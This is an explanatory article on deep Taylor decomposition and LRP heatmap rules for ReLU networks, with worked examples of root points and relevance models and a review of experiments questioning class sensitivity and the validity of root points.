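If the example neuron's bias changes from −0.5 to 2, the condition no longer holds and the pre-activation rises to 3.5. At the far end of the z-plus segment, (0, 1, 0), the pre-activation is still 1, so the segment contains no root. The formula still returns the same shares, 0.8, 0 and 0.2, but they now correspond to a root at (−0.8, 1, −0.4), which is outside the domain. Nothing in the calculation reveals this. There is a permissible root at (2, 4.5, 1), but reaching it requires raising the inhibiting input.

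The bounded-input segment still contains a root in this case, because the pre-activation at its corner, (−1, 3, −1), is −2.5. No permitted input gives a lower pre-activation than this corner, so the segment contains a root whenever the domain does.

Montavon and colleagues add max(0, b_j) to the denominators of the z-plus and bounded-input rules so that positive biases can absorb relevance. With a bias of 2, the z-plus denominator for the example neuron grows from 2.5 to 4.5, and the bias absorbs 44% of the relevance. The input scores remain non-negative, but they no longer add up to the neuron's relevance.

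### The nearest root on a segment and the nearest root in the domain

Montavon and colleagues describe the z-plus and bounded-input rules as using the nearest root on their respective segments. Once a segment has crossed the hinge, the neuron's output stays at zero, so every point beyond the crossing is also a root, and the nearest root is the crossing itself. This is a much weaker property than the one behind the w-squared rule because it involves no comparison with roots in other directions.

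A table of properties in the 2015 paper has a row for whether each method finds the nearest root in the input domain, with "yes" for the w-squared rule and "no" for the z-plus and bounded-input rules. The summary table in the 2017 journal version omits this row. The 2016 summary describes the z-plus direction as "not necessarily optimal".

For the example neuron, the w-squared root, (1.556, 1.444, 0.778), has no negative coordinates, so other ReLU neurons could produce it. It is 0.667 away from the input, while the z-plus root is 0.894 away. It also lies between −1 and 3 in every coordinate and is slightly nearer than the bounded-input root, which is 0.687 away. The w-squared root is therefore the nearest permissible root for this input in all three domains. Always choosing the nearest permissible root would give the inhibiting input 0.444 of the relevance, but the z-plus rule gives it none.

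The w-squared rule cannot replace the others because its root is sometimes outside the domain, as it was for the input (2, 0.5, 0). The nearest non-negative root for that input is (1.5, 1, 0), at a distance of 0.707, and it splits the relevance equally between the first two inputs. The z-plus root is (1, 0.5, 0), at a distance of 1, and it assigns all the relevance to the first input.

In the journal version, Montavon and colleagues say that finding the nearest root in a constrained space "can be difficult", and the 2016 summary says that it would require solving an optimisation problem. For one neuron with non-negative inputs, the problem is not very hard. The nearest root has coordinates

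max(0, x_i − λ w_ij)

where λ is the positive number that brings the pre-activation to zero. Increasing λ lowers the exciting inputs until they reach zero and raises the inhibiting ones. The pre-activation therefore falls steadily, and a simple numerical search finds the right value. But this would mean a separate search for every active neuron, whereas the z-plus rule needs no search. The reason for preferring z-plus is thus mainly computational. Consistency gives no reason to prefer it, because the nearest permissible root also produces non-negative scores that add up to R_j.

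It is less clear how much the distance matters. The expansion of a single ReLU neuron is exact from any point on its hinge, so the remaining argument for a nearby root is about interpretation. The argument is that a nearby root changes less of the input, so comparing the input with it isolates what made the neuron active. By that standard, the z-rule has the worst root of the four in this example, at a distance of 1.633. Samek and colleagues similarly criticize LRP-0, whose reference point is the origin, arguing that a reference so far from the data is likely to bring irrelevant factors into the explanation.

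The z-plus rule has one advantage over both the w-squared rule and the nearest permissible root. It never gives relevance to an input of zero, because its numerator contains x_i. The w-squared rule gives 0.111 to the third input of (2, 0.5, 0), and the nearest permissible root can also give relevance to a zero input if that input's weight is negative. This does no harm when the inputs are pixels, but when they are ReLU neurons, a neuron that outputs zero would hold relevance without any activity to pass it on to. Kindermans and colleagues avoid this by restricting the w-squared direction to nonzero inputs. For (2, 0.5, 0), their modified rule gives shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the same as the nearest permissible root.

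## How is the argument extended to a deep network?

The one-layer derivation relies on each detection neuron's relevance equaling its output. In a deeper network, this is guaranteed only for the output neuron. Suppose a hidden neuron outputs 3 and excites the output neuron, but inhibition from other hidden neurons reduces the output neuron's output to 1. Under the z-plus rule, the hidden neuron can then receive at most 1 unit of relevance, so its relevance depends on the other neurons in its layer.

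Samek and colleagues point out that a neuron's relevance is still a function of the values in the layer below. Those values determine everything the network computes above them, and therefore all the relevance propagated back down. But this function includes the upper part of the network twice, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. Expanding it directly would bring back the problems of expanding the whole network.

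Montavon and colleagues replace the function with a relevance model, a simpler function that predicts a neuron's relevance from the values below it. They give it the same form as the one-layer network so that the rules they have already derived apply to it. The 2015 paper contains two such models, only one of which needs training.

### The min-max model

The networks in the 2015 paper alternate detection layers, made of ReLU neurons, with pooling layers, which combine groups of detection neurons into single values. The trained model, called the min-max model, predicts the relevance R_k of a pooled value from the inputs x_i of the detection layer beneath it:

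y_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i v_ij + a_j)

R̂_k = Σ_j y_j

The weights v_ij belong to the relevance model and differ from the network's own weights. The bias a_j carries information down from the layers above:

a_j = min(0, Σ_l R_l v_lj + d_j)

Here R_l is the relevance of neuron l in the next detection layer up, and v_lj and d_j are further trained parameters. The minimum keeps the bias at or below zero, as the one-layer derivation requires. A strongly negative bias switches unit j off. In a digit detector, for example, the same curved stroke might belong to the digit of interest or to a distractor next to it. The nearby pixels look alike in both cases, but the relevance in the higher layer differs, so the bias can switch the unit off when the stroke belongs to the distractor.

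Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average of (R̂_k − R_k)² over the data, where R̂_k is the predicted relevance and R_k is the relevance that the layers above assigned. The model then passes the predicted relevance to the inputs x_i by the usual rules, so any prediction error changes the heatmap's total. If a pooled value has a relevance of 5 and the model predicts 4.6, the inputs receive 4.6 and 0.4 is lost. Montavon and colleagues therefore call the method approximately conservative.

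The derivation also treats a_j as a constant, although a_j depends on the relevance above, which in turn depends on the inputs x_i. Montavon and colleagues say only that the dependence is weak.

The main drawback of a trained relevance model is the extra training. For the two-layer digit network, it took 300,000 iterations, as many as training the network itself. Because the problem is not convex, training can also end in different solutions, so two people explaining the same network could get different heatmaps. A large image classifier may take weeks to train, and Montavon and colleagues did not want to train additional models for all its neurons. The training-free model gave heatmaps of similar quality on the digit network, and they used only that model on large networks.

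### The training-free model

The training-free model assumes that the layer above has already used the z-plus rule. In the 2015 version, the relevance of a pooled value is a product of three factors:

R_k = (Σ_j x_j) · c_k · d_k

The first factor is the sum of the detection neurons that feed the pooled value. The factor c_k is the ratio of the pooled value to that sum, and d_k summarises how strongly the layers above respond to the pooled value. Montavon and colleagues treat c_k and d_k as constants, so the product is a sum of ReLU neurons multiplied by a constant, which has the same form as the one-layer network.

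In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues give a simpler version with a single factor. They assume that the relevance of every neuron j in some layer has the form

R_j = x_j c_j, with c_j positive and constant

This is true of the output neuron, whose relevance equals its value, so its factor is 1. Because c_j is positive, it can move inside the maximum:

R_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i w_ij c_j + b_j c_j)

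The right-hand side is an ordinary ReLU neuron with weights w_ij c_j and bias b_j c_j, which the tutorial calls a relevance neuron. Multiplying the pre-activation by the positive constant c_j does not change where it equals zero, so the relevance neuron has the same root points as neuron j. In the general propagation formula, c_j appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the z-plus rule has the same form as for one layer.

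To repeat the argument one layer further down, the relevance of the lower neurons must have the same product form. Adding up what neuron i receives under the z-plus rule and taking x_i outside the sum gives R_i = x_i c_i, with

c_i = Σ_j pos(w_ij) · [x_j / Σ_i' x_i' pos(w_i'j)] · c_j

The new factor c_i is never negative. It is zero only if neuron i excites no neuron that has relevance, in which case neuron i has no relevance to pass on. If c_i is also constant, the same argument applies to each earlier layer in turn, down to the inputs.

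But c_i is not exactly constant, because its formula contains the values x_i' of the whole layer, including x_i itself. The tutorial calls it "approximately constant" because its dependence on x_i is "diluted by two nested sums". The inner sum runs over all the inputs of neuron j, so x_i is one term among many, and the outer sum runs over all the neurons that i feeds. Changing x_i alone should therefore barely change c_i in a wide layer. An earlier summary by Samek and colleagues gives the same reason. The argument is qualitative and does not bound how much c_i can vary.

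The variation comes from the fraction in square brackets. Its denominator is the total excitation that neuron j receives, and its numerator is what remains after subtracting inhibition and the bias. If neuron j has no negative weights and no bias, the fraction is exactly 1 whenever the neuron is active. In a network made only of such neurons, every c_i would be a fixed sum of products of weights, and the assumption would hold exactly. The approximation gets worse when the share of excitation removed by inhibition varies from one input to another.

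If this assumption is wrong, the heatmap's total does not change. The rule distributes the actual relevance R_j whatever the value of c_j, so with non-positive biases the scores still add up to the output. Checking the total would therefore not show that relevance had gone to the wrong inputs under the training-free model, although it would reveal a poor fit in the min-max model.

Researchers still use relevance models of this kind. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) applies one to support vector machines, which classify an input by comparing it with stored training examples called support vectors. The relevance of a pair of support vectors is a product of terms that all depend on the input, and the method holds some of these terms constant. According to the paper, this is most accurate under certain conditions,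 for example when a single pair dominates the decision. The 2017 tutorial gives no comparable conditions for deep networks.

### Why every hidden layer uses the z-plus rule

Montavon and colleagues concluded in 2015 that every layer except the first must use the z-plus rule, because each step of the argument passes a product x_i c_i to the next, and the other three rules do not produce a suitable one.

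The w-squared rule can give relevance to a neuron whose output x_i is zero, but multiplying zero by a finite factor c_i can't produce positive relevance. Even if x_i is small and positive, c_i would have to be very large and would change sharply with x_i. The bounded-input rule has the same problem, because it gives relevance to an inhibiting neuron at zero. It also requires an upper limit, which ReLU outputs don't have. The z-rule does contain the factor x_i, but its c_i can be negative, in which case the relevance neuron's output is never above zero.

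The first layer's rule does not have to preserve the product form, because no layer below it redistributes the relevance further. The rule can depend on the input domain alone, so a typical deep Taylor explanation of an image uses the bounded-input rule for the pixels and the z-plus rule in every other layer.

In a later chapter, Samek and colleagues also apply the dilution argument to LRP-0, the epsilon rule and the gamma rule. They describe c_j only as a constant and no longer require it to be positive. Without that requirement, the argument allows several rules in the hidden layers.

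### Biases, pooling and normalization

Large trained networks contain components that the derivation does not cover. The most common are positive biases. Montavon and colleagues treat each one as an extra neuron that always outputs 1 and absorbs some of the relevance. These losses compound across layers, so if biases absorb a tenth of the relevance in each of ten layers, only about 35% of the output is attributed to the pixels.

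This treatment also weakens the link to the input domain. The z-plus search lowers every exciting input, including the extra neuron. For the previous section's example neuron with a bias of 2, the search lowers the extra neuron's output from 1 to 0.22. The network can never produce this root, because the extra neuron's output is fixed at 1.

The sample code in the 2017 tutorial instead sets the bias to zero when it computes the shares. This conserves relevance, but the implied root may have negative coordinates, as it did for the example neuron. The tutorial recommends avoiding this problem by forcing biases to be zero or negative during training, which only people who train their own network can do. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) describes how biases are handled as one of the main differences between versions of LRP.

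Sum-pooling and average-pooling fit the theory without any changes, because they are linear layers with positive weights. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a group, does not. The original LRP paper gave all the relevance to the largest value. Montavon and colleagues instead divide it in proportion to the values:

R_j = [x_j / Σ_j' x_j'] · R_k

If a group contains two neurons with values 3 and 2.9, the original method gives all the relevance to the first, and a small increase in the second value would move all of it to the second. The proportional rule gives them 51% and 49%, and these shares change gradually as the values change. However, the proportional rule relies on a constant pooling ratio, which max-pooling does not have. The ratio in this group is 3/5.9, or 0.51, but it would rise to 1 if the second value fell to zero. The tutorial advises using sum-pooling or average-pooling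 where possible. Later work has often kept the original method for max-pooling. Examples are the chapter by Samek and colleagues and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which explains networks by splitting each layer into a positive and a negative part.

Normalization layers rescale a layer's values to keep them in a convenient range. In their experiments on large image classifiers, Montavon and colleagues skipped these layers when propagating relevance back through the network. Batch normalization, a common type, multiplies and shifts each value by fixed amounts after training. Samek and colleagues therefore merge it into the neighbouring layer before computing relevance. This leaves the network's output unchanged, but the shift becomes part of the bias and can make a negative bias positive.

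Layer normalization is harder to handle because it rescales by the variance of the current input's values. A common workaround, according to *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition*, is to treat that variance as locally constant, which is the same kind of approximation as treating the factor c_j as constant.

Many newer networks also contain residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *Hidden Monotonicity* divides relevance evenly between the two branches. For a sum of non-negative values, deep Taylor decomposition would instead divide relevance in proportion to what each branch contributes.

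### A network in which the factor is not constant

A small example, which does not come from any of these papers, shows what can go wrong when c_j varies. The network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

a_1 = max(0, x_1 + x_2)

a_2 = max(0, x_2)

f = max(0, a_1 − a_2)

For non-negative inputs, the second input enters through a_1 and cancels through a_2, so f = x_1. An explanation of f at x = (2, 1) should presumably give all the relevance to the first input.

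At this point, a_1 = 3, a_2 = 1 and f = 2. The output neuron has a positive weight only on a_1, so the z-plus rule gives a_1 a relevance of 2 and a_2 a relevance of 0. The neuron a_1 then divides its relevance between the inputs in the ratio 2 to 1, so the first input receives 1.333 and the second 0.667.

The mistake occurs in the step from a_1 to the inputs. Under the relevance model, the relevance of a_1 is a constant (here 2/3) times a_1, or (2/3)(x_1 + x_2), which rises with either input. The true relevance of a_1 is f = a_1 − a_2 = x_1. Expanding this function instead gives scores of 2 for x_1 and 0 for x_2.

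The true factor is c_1 = x_1 / (x_1 + x_2). Raising the second input by 1% raises a_1 by a third of a percent and lowers c_1 by the same percentage, so their product does not change. The variation in c_1 is therefore as large as the variation in a_1 that the expansion is supposed to measure. The expansion is accurate only if c_1 varies much less than a_1 does.

Wider layers do not solve the problem. Suppose the network has 100 copies of each hidden neuron and the output neuron takes the average of each set. Changing a single copy of a_1 by 1% changes its factor by 0.005%, compared with 0.5% in the original network. This is the dilution that Montavon and colleagues describe, but the inputs still receive 1.333 and 0.667. Their argument considers one hidden neuron changing on its own, whereas changing an input changes all the copies together. Real networks don't contain exact copies, but neurons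 in the same layer often respond to the same parts of an image.

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* also questions the assumption that c_j is constant. It argues that this cannot hold over all inputs, because a different input can produce a completely different output. It accepts that c_j might be locally constant if the root point is in the same linear region as the input, which is not guaranteed. The example shows that even sharing a linear region is not enough for the z-plus rule. The network has the same gradient, (1, 0), for all positive inputs, yet c_1 takes every value between 0 and 1 across them.

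The z-rule gives the correct scores here. It assigns 3 to a_1 and −1 to a_2. The first input then receives 2, and the second receives 0 because the 1 from a_1 and the −1 from a_2 cancel. The factors are 1 and −1 for all positive inputs. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* explains this by showing that, in ReLU networks without biases, the factors under LRP-0 follow the same formula as the gradient, which is constant within a linear region. But the 2017 argument rules out negative factors. For this network, the z-plus rule's factors are never negative, though they are not constant.

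A min-max model could also have assigned the relevance correctly. It has to predict a relevance of x_1, which a single unit with a weight of 1 on the first input and 0 on the second reproduces exactly, so it would pass all the relevance to the first input. The training-free model cannot do this because it uses the network's own weights into a_1, which are equal.

### Evidence before cancellation

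One can defend the z-plus scores as showing the evidence for the output before any of it cancels. The tutorial describes the z-plus rule as sharing relevance among neurons in proportion to their excitatory effect. The second input excites a_1, which excites the output, so on this reading it belongs in the heatmap even though its inhibiting effect through a_2 cancels its whole contribution.

Samek and colleagues also give a practical reason for favouring positive contributions. In a deep stack of convolutional layers, the main layers of most image classifiers, it can be difficult to work out whether an individual pixel has a positive or negative effect. They consider it more practical to give relevance to a group of pixels, which this approach does. That may be enough for someone who wants to know which region of a photograph a classifier responded to.

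The defence describes the z-plus rule well, but accepting it means giving up part of the original justification. Deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to derive the scores by expanding each neuron's relevance, but expanding the true relevance of a_1 gives the second input a score of zero. The z-plus scores also differ from the evidence before cancellation. That evidence is 2 from the first input and 1 from the second, and the rule reduces both by a third so that they add up to the output.

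The scaling can make the heatmap very misleading when a lot of evidence cancels. If the second input rises from 1 to 100, the example network still outputs 2. The z-plus rule now gives 0.04 to the first input, which determines the output, and 1.96 to the second, which has no effect on it.

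## What have experiments shown about the resulting heatmaps?

In the 2015 paper, Montavon and colleagues tested their rules on handwritten digits and then on photographs. For the digit tests, they made images 28 pixels high and 56 wide from MNIST, a standard collection. The network had to output 100 if the image contained a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 if it did not. A digit from 4 to 9 appeared alongside as a distractor. Because every positive image had the same target value, each had roughly the same amount of relevance to distribute.

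Montavon and colleagues compared four methods on the first network, which had a single layer of 400 detection neurons, with biases held at or below zero during training. All four methods placed most of the relevance on the digit to be detected, but the heatmaps differed in other ways.

| Method | Appearance of the heatmaps |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Uneven and incomplete, with considerable relevance along the empty border |
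| Whole-network expansion near a root | Selective, but not fully complete |
| w-squared rule | Blurred, and not perfectly aligned with the digit |
| Bounded-input rule | Blurred, but complete and well aligned |

The second network had two layers of 400 detection neurons. It summed the first layer's outputs in groups of four, which gave the second layer 100 inputs. On this network, sensitivity analysis and the whole-network expansion produced noisy, incomplete heatmaps. The deep Taylor heatmaps looked much as they had for one layer, with either the min-max model or the training-free one. This supports the idea that many small expansions handle depth better than one large expansion, though the comparison covered only one and two layers.

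### Guaranteed properties and tested ones

Montavon and colleagues used scatter plots to compare the network's output with the sum of the pixel scores in each digit heatmap, and histograms to check for negative scores. For the one-layer rules and the training-free model, the sums matched the outputs and no score was negative.

The algebra guarantees both results for any network that meets the theory's conditions, whatever the network has learned. A network with random weights and non-positive biases would have produced equally good plots, and so would a heatmap that spread the output evenly over all the pixels. The plots are therefore a check on the code, and they are more informative for methods without this guarantee, such as the min-max model, whose totals were close but not exactly equal to the output.

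The relevance fell mostly on the target digit instead of the distractor. Neither conservation nor positivity requires this, so it is evidence for the method. But Montavon and colleagues judged where the relevance fell from example heatmaps, and did not report what share each digit received.

They also judged the heatmaps for photographs by eye. They applied the training-free method to CaffeNet and GoogLeNet and showed the heatmaps for eight pictures from Pixabay and Wikimedia Commons, plus a closer study of a volcano. The heatmaps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head, the flame above some matches, the wheels of a motorcycle and both frogs in a picture of two. The results were worse for some sheep against a background of the same colour and for a scooter in a busy street, where a significant amount of relevance went to the background.

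The failures are hard to interpret because nobody knows which pixels the networks actually used. Montavon and colleagues suggest that the difficult scenes confused both the network and the heatmapping procedure, and visual inspection cannot separate the two effects. The successes are ambiguous too. CaffeNet and GoogLeNet produced similar heatmaps, which they took as a sign that the method works well across architectures. But the heatmaps would also be similar if the method marked prominent objects without depending much on how each network used them.

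The supplement compares deep Taylor decomposition with the older LRP rules, with mixed results. The deep Taylor heatmaps looked similar in every setting and needed no tuning, unlike the LRP ones. Some LRP settings left relevance on the distractor digit or put negative relevance on black areas. But the LRP heatmaps were sharper, assigned very little evidence to irrelevant parts of the image, and showed less of a grid-like artefact that convolutional networks can cause. Montavon and colleagues wrote of the "superiority of LRP on these particular aspects" and left explaining it to future work.

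### Smoothness and pixel removal

In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues proposed two ways to measure the quality of a heatmap. The first is continuity, which means that nearly identical inputs should get nearly identical explanations. They quantify it by the largest value, over all pairs of inputs, of

‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

The numerator adds up the changes in the scores, and the denominator is the distance between the two inputs.

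Their example is the function max(x_1, x_2) for positive inputs, where gradient times input jumps from one input to the other. They compute it by halving the sum of three hidden neurons:

h_1 = max(0, x_1 − x_2), h_2 = max(0, x_2 − x_1), h_3 = max(0, x_1 + x_2)

f = (h_1 + h_2 + h_3) / 2

When x_1 is larger, the z-plus rule gives it x_1 − x_2/2 and gives x_2 a score of x_2/2. The two scores are equal when the inputs are equal, so neither score jumps at that point. The formula also guarantees this smoothness under the theory's conditions, because a neuron's relevance shrinks to zero before the neuron switches off.

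Smooth scores may still not be sensible. For positive inputs, the same function can also be written with two hidden neurons, as f = max(0, x_1 − x_2) + max(0, x_2). The table gives the scores of the first and second input for both versions.

| Method | Scores at (1.01, 1) | Scores at (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, either network | 1.01 and 0 | 0 and 1.01 |
| z-plus, three hidden neurons | 0.51 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.51 |
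| z-plus, two hidden neurons | 0.01 and 1 | 0 and 1.01 |

The z-plus scores change smoothly in both networks, but in the two-neuron version the second input gets almost all the relevance even when it is the smaller one. Unlike gradient times input, which depends only on the function being computed, the z-plus rule also depends on how the network computes that function.

In the tutorial, Montavon and colleagues also ran a test on a trained convolutional network. They moved a handwritten 2 from left to right across the image and tracked the relevance in each quarter of the image. The network's output changed relatively little, but the scores from sensitivity analysis and gradient times input varied strongly. Only the deep Taylor scores changed reasonably smoothly.

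The second measure is selectivity, which they tested by repeatedly blacking out the 4 by 4 patch with the highest relevance and recording the classification score. The faster the score falls, the better the heatmap has identified the pixels that matter. Deep Taylor decomposition did better than sensitivity analysis and gradient times input in their illustration. They caution that the result depends to some extent on how one removes the pixels, because an image with black squares may be unlike anything the network saw in training.

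The rules guarantee conservation but not a steep fall in this curve, so deep Taylor decomposition could have done poorly on the test. But the comparison didn't include the other LRP rules. The tutorial also recommends using pixel removal to choose among propagation rules when the default ones give disappointing results, and a good score on the same test is then no longer independent support for the chosen rule.

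### Heatmaps for different classes

An image classifier has a separate output neuron for each class, and one can propagate relevance from any of them. If a heatmap explains the network's score for "cat", the heatmap for "dog" should usually look different, because the two outputs use different weights.

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), Gu, Yang and Tresp tested whether heatmaps change with the class being explained. They applied the standard deep Taylor combination of the bounded-input and z-plus rules to three pre-trained classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet. For each photograph, they made one heatmap for each of the three highest-scoring classes and a fourth for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. The four heatmaps were almost identical.

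Gu and colleagues attributed the similarity of heatmaps for different classes to the pattern of active neurons, which is the same whichever class is being explained. This cannot be the whole reason, because gradient times input uses the same pattern, yet *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) found that its heatmaps do change with the class. The study tested a wide range of methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper network with residual connections, using 200 photographs.

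One test compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class, using a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. Deep Taylor decomposition was among the methods that scored very close to 1, while methods that did respond to the class scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Another test replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer and working backward. The z-plus heatmaps stayed similar even after the randomization had reached the convolutional layers.

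The z-plus rule multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices tends toward a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same pattern. The later layers can then change only the overall strength of the heatmap, and rescaling the heatmap for display removes this difference.

The theorem behind this explanation concerns infinitely long products, so Sixt and colleagues also measured how strong the effect is in real networks. They replaced the relevance at a high layer with random numbers, propagated it down, and compared the directions of the resulting vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Even on a small network with six layers, the median similarity under z-plus was above 0.999999. The vectors also converged under the α = 2, β = 1 setting, which allows negative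 relevance.

A consistency check would not reveal that a method produces the same heatmap, apart from its strength, for different classes. If a network gives "cat" a score of 10 and "dog" a score of 5, the same heatmap, at half the strength for "dog", can satisfy conservation and positivity for both. Most of the usual test images would not reveal the problem either, because they contain a single object, and a heatmap that marks that object looks right for whatever class the network predicts. The two-digit images used in 2015 did contain a distractor, but the networks tested on them were shallow and had only one output, so there was no second class to explain.

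In their 2017 tutorial, the method's developers advise keeping the number of fully connected layers low, because LRP tends to spread relevance over too many neurons in them. Later versions of LRP that use different rules in different layers produce heatmaps that again depend somewhat on the class.

Gibaru and Nyiri found the same insensitivity in a November 2026 experiment on 200 photographs. Every rule they tested except LRP-0 ranked the pixels in almost the same order for a second class as for the first. They also found that heatmaps that cover the object score well on tests based on removing or keeping pixels. This weakens the evidence from the tutorial's pixel-removal curve. Blacking out the main object will probably lower the score of the predicted class, so a method can do well on the test by finding the object, even if its heatmap hardly depends on the class.

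### The dispute over CLEVR-XAI

A benchmark with known answers seemed to contradict these results. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used computer-generated scenes of simple solid shapes on a plain grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question about it, such as what colour a particular object is. The background carries no information, so they assumed that a good explanation should mark the objects the question concerns, and they produced a mask showing exactly where those objects are.

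The benchmark has 10,000 images, each with 3 to 10 objects. It includes 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 more complex questions that can involve several. Arras and colleagues used two measures. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that falls inside the mask. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. Neither measure requires altering the image, as pixel removal does.

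They compared ten explanation methods on a relation network, which is designed to reason about pairs of objects. The network answered 93.3% of questions correctly. In the 2022 journal version, they reported that the z-plus heatmaps corresponded closely to the objects in the questions. They suggested that the insensitivity to later layers might dominate only in networks with very many layers. The result for six layers in *When Explanations Lie* counts against this.

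Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They trained their own relation network, which reached 93.47% accuracy, and computed 1,000 z-plus heatmaps for the correct answer. In one test, they kept the question but explained an incorrect answer of the same kind, such as "sphere" instead of "cube". In a second test, they asked a different question about the same image.

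The heatmaps highlighted different regions when Sixt and Landgraf changed the question, but looked the same when they changed the answer. The numerical difference between the two cases was less pronounced, because most pixels barely changed in either. But after each heatmap was scaled to run from 0 to 1, about ten times as many pixels differed by close to 1 when the question changed as when the answer did.

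Both findings can be true because the question and the answer enter the calculation at different points. The relation network first reduces the image to an 8 by 8 grid of features. It then forms all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of grid positions and attaches an encoding of the question to each pair, so the question affects the activity of every later layer. Training has aligned this encoding with the image features, so positions that match the question produce stronger activity. The z-plus rule shares relevance in proportion to activity, so those positions receive more relevance.

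The network processes the image and the question in the same way whether one afterwards explains "cube" or "sphere". Only the starting point of the backward pass differs, and most of that difference has disappeared by the time the relevance reaches the pixels. Comparing the heatmaps with the masks cannot reveal this, because the masks depend on the question and not on the answer being explained.

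Arguably, the heatmaps should not change much in this test. If the question asks for the shape of the red object, the evidence for both "cube" and "sphere" is on that object, so a method that only shows which regions the network used would be right to mark it both times. This makes the test weaker evidence against the method than the one on photographs, where the evidence for two classes can lie in different places. Such a heatmap still doesn't explain why the network answered "cube" and not "sphere". Sixt and Landgraf add that if someone altered the network to predict spheres instead of cubes, the heatmap would not show the change.

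The high scores on CLEVR-XAI are thus good evidence that z-plus heatmaps can locate what a question refers to in this kind of network. They may not carry over to ordinary image classifiers, which have no question to influence their hidden layers. Arras and colleagues similarly noted, when they chose the task, that a classifier processes an image almost identically for all classes until its last layer, so similar heatmaps for different classes would not be surprising.

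### Tests outside the theory's conditions

Two experiments from 2026 applied the z-plus rule to networks that the 2015 theory does not cover. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that weather researchers use as a simple model of chaos. The network's forecasts were extremely accurate. Because the equations are known, the researchers could calculate how much each variable should influence the forecast and compare the results with the explanations.

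They applied LRP alpha-1 beta-0, which is equivalent to the z-plus rule, in only one layer and used the epsilon rule in the others. Even so, the correlation with gradient times input was only 0.68, compared with 0.95 for the epsilon and gamma rules. When they ignored the signs of the scores, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.90. Most of the other methods they tested also matched the physical calculations much better than alpha-1 beta-0 did.

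As Higgs and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison favours rules that behave like gradient times input, because the physical reference for this group of methods multiplies each variable by a derivative. The result still matters for choosing a rule. Deep Taylor decomposition assumes that the output is never negative and measures evidence for something. But a forecast can rise or fall, and the influences that push it down are as important as those that push it up, so a rule that leaves out opposing influences is poorly suited to forecasting.

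Gibaru and Nyiri tested ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier whose hidden values can be negative. The z-plus rule failed even to conserve relevance, losing a median of 45% of the output over the same 200 photographs. The losses occurred where the network adds two branches and both contributions are negative, because the rule shares relevance in proportion to positive contributions and there were none. A version with a fallback for such cases conserved the total. The setting with α = 2 did too, but its positive and negative scores grew so large that their absolute values added up to a median of 21 times the output.

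## Are the chosen root points valid places to expand the network?

Sixt and Landgraf looked for a fault in the underlying mathematics because the z-plus rule produced similar heatmaps for different classes. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is only sure to be exact if the root point and the input are in the same linear region. One of their objections in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* is that, as they argue, the propagation rules often use root points in a different region from the input.

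Expanding each neuron separately seems to avoid this problem, because a single ReLU neuron has only one hinge. But that is true of the neuron's output, whereas deep Taylor decomposition distributes the neuron's relevance. The relevance also depends on the layers above, and those layers have hinges of their own. A network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output neuron shows the effect:

a = max(0, x)

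f = max(0, a − 1)

The hidden neuron's output has a hinge at x = 0, but its relevance equals the network output, f(x) = max(0, x − 1), which has a hinge at x = 1. At x = 3, the neuron outputs 3 and receives a relevance of 2. A first-order expansion of the relevance at x = 0 has zero value and zero slope, so the entire relevance of 2 ends up in the remainder.

Sixt and Landgraf generalise this in their Proposition 1, which states that expanding layer by layer cannot enlarge the region of permitted roots. At every layer, this region lies inside the linear region of the network from that layer to the output.

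The proof starts at the output and works down. At the last layer, the relevance is the network's output, so the two regions are the same. One layer further down, a candidate root must map through that layer to a point inside the region already permitted above it. The extra layer can add hinges, but it cannot remove this restriction. The same step applies to every earlier layer.

The proposition also limits how far a root can be from the input, since the root cannot lie beyond the edge of the region. In a deep network, that edge may be very close to the input.

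### Why depth multiplies the regions

Each first-layer neuron's hinge is a straight cut through input space. A second-layer neuron computes a different linear function in each of the resulting pieces, so its hinge can bend at every first-layer cut and divide many pieces at once. The third layer can divide those smaller pieces in the same way.

One can see how quickly the number grows with a function that needs only two ReLU neurons:

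t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 1/2)

Between x = 0 and x = 1, it rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has two linear pieces. Feeding its output into a second copy gives four pieces, and a third copy gives eight. Ten copies use 20 neurons and produce 1,024 pieces, whereas a single layer of 20 neurons could produce at most 21 for a single input variable. The biases are all zero or −1/2, so the theory's condition on biases does not prevent this growth.

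Each of the 1,024 pieces has a root at one end, so a valid root always exists in this example, but it is less than 0.001 away from the input. As with the nearest root of an image classifier, comparing the input with a point that close would give little information about what produced the output.

Sixt and Landgraf cite a 2014 analysis by Montúfar and colleagues for the claim that the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The example shows that such growth is possible, but a trained network may have far fewer regions than the maximum.

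Some linear regions contain no root. The earlier two-neuron network, f(x) = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2), is linear above x = 2, and its output there is always greater than 1. No search can therefore find a root of the whole network in the same linear region as the input x = 3.

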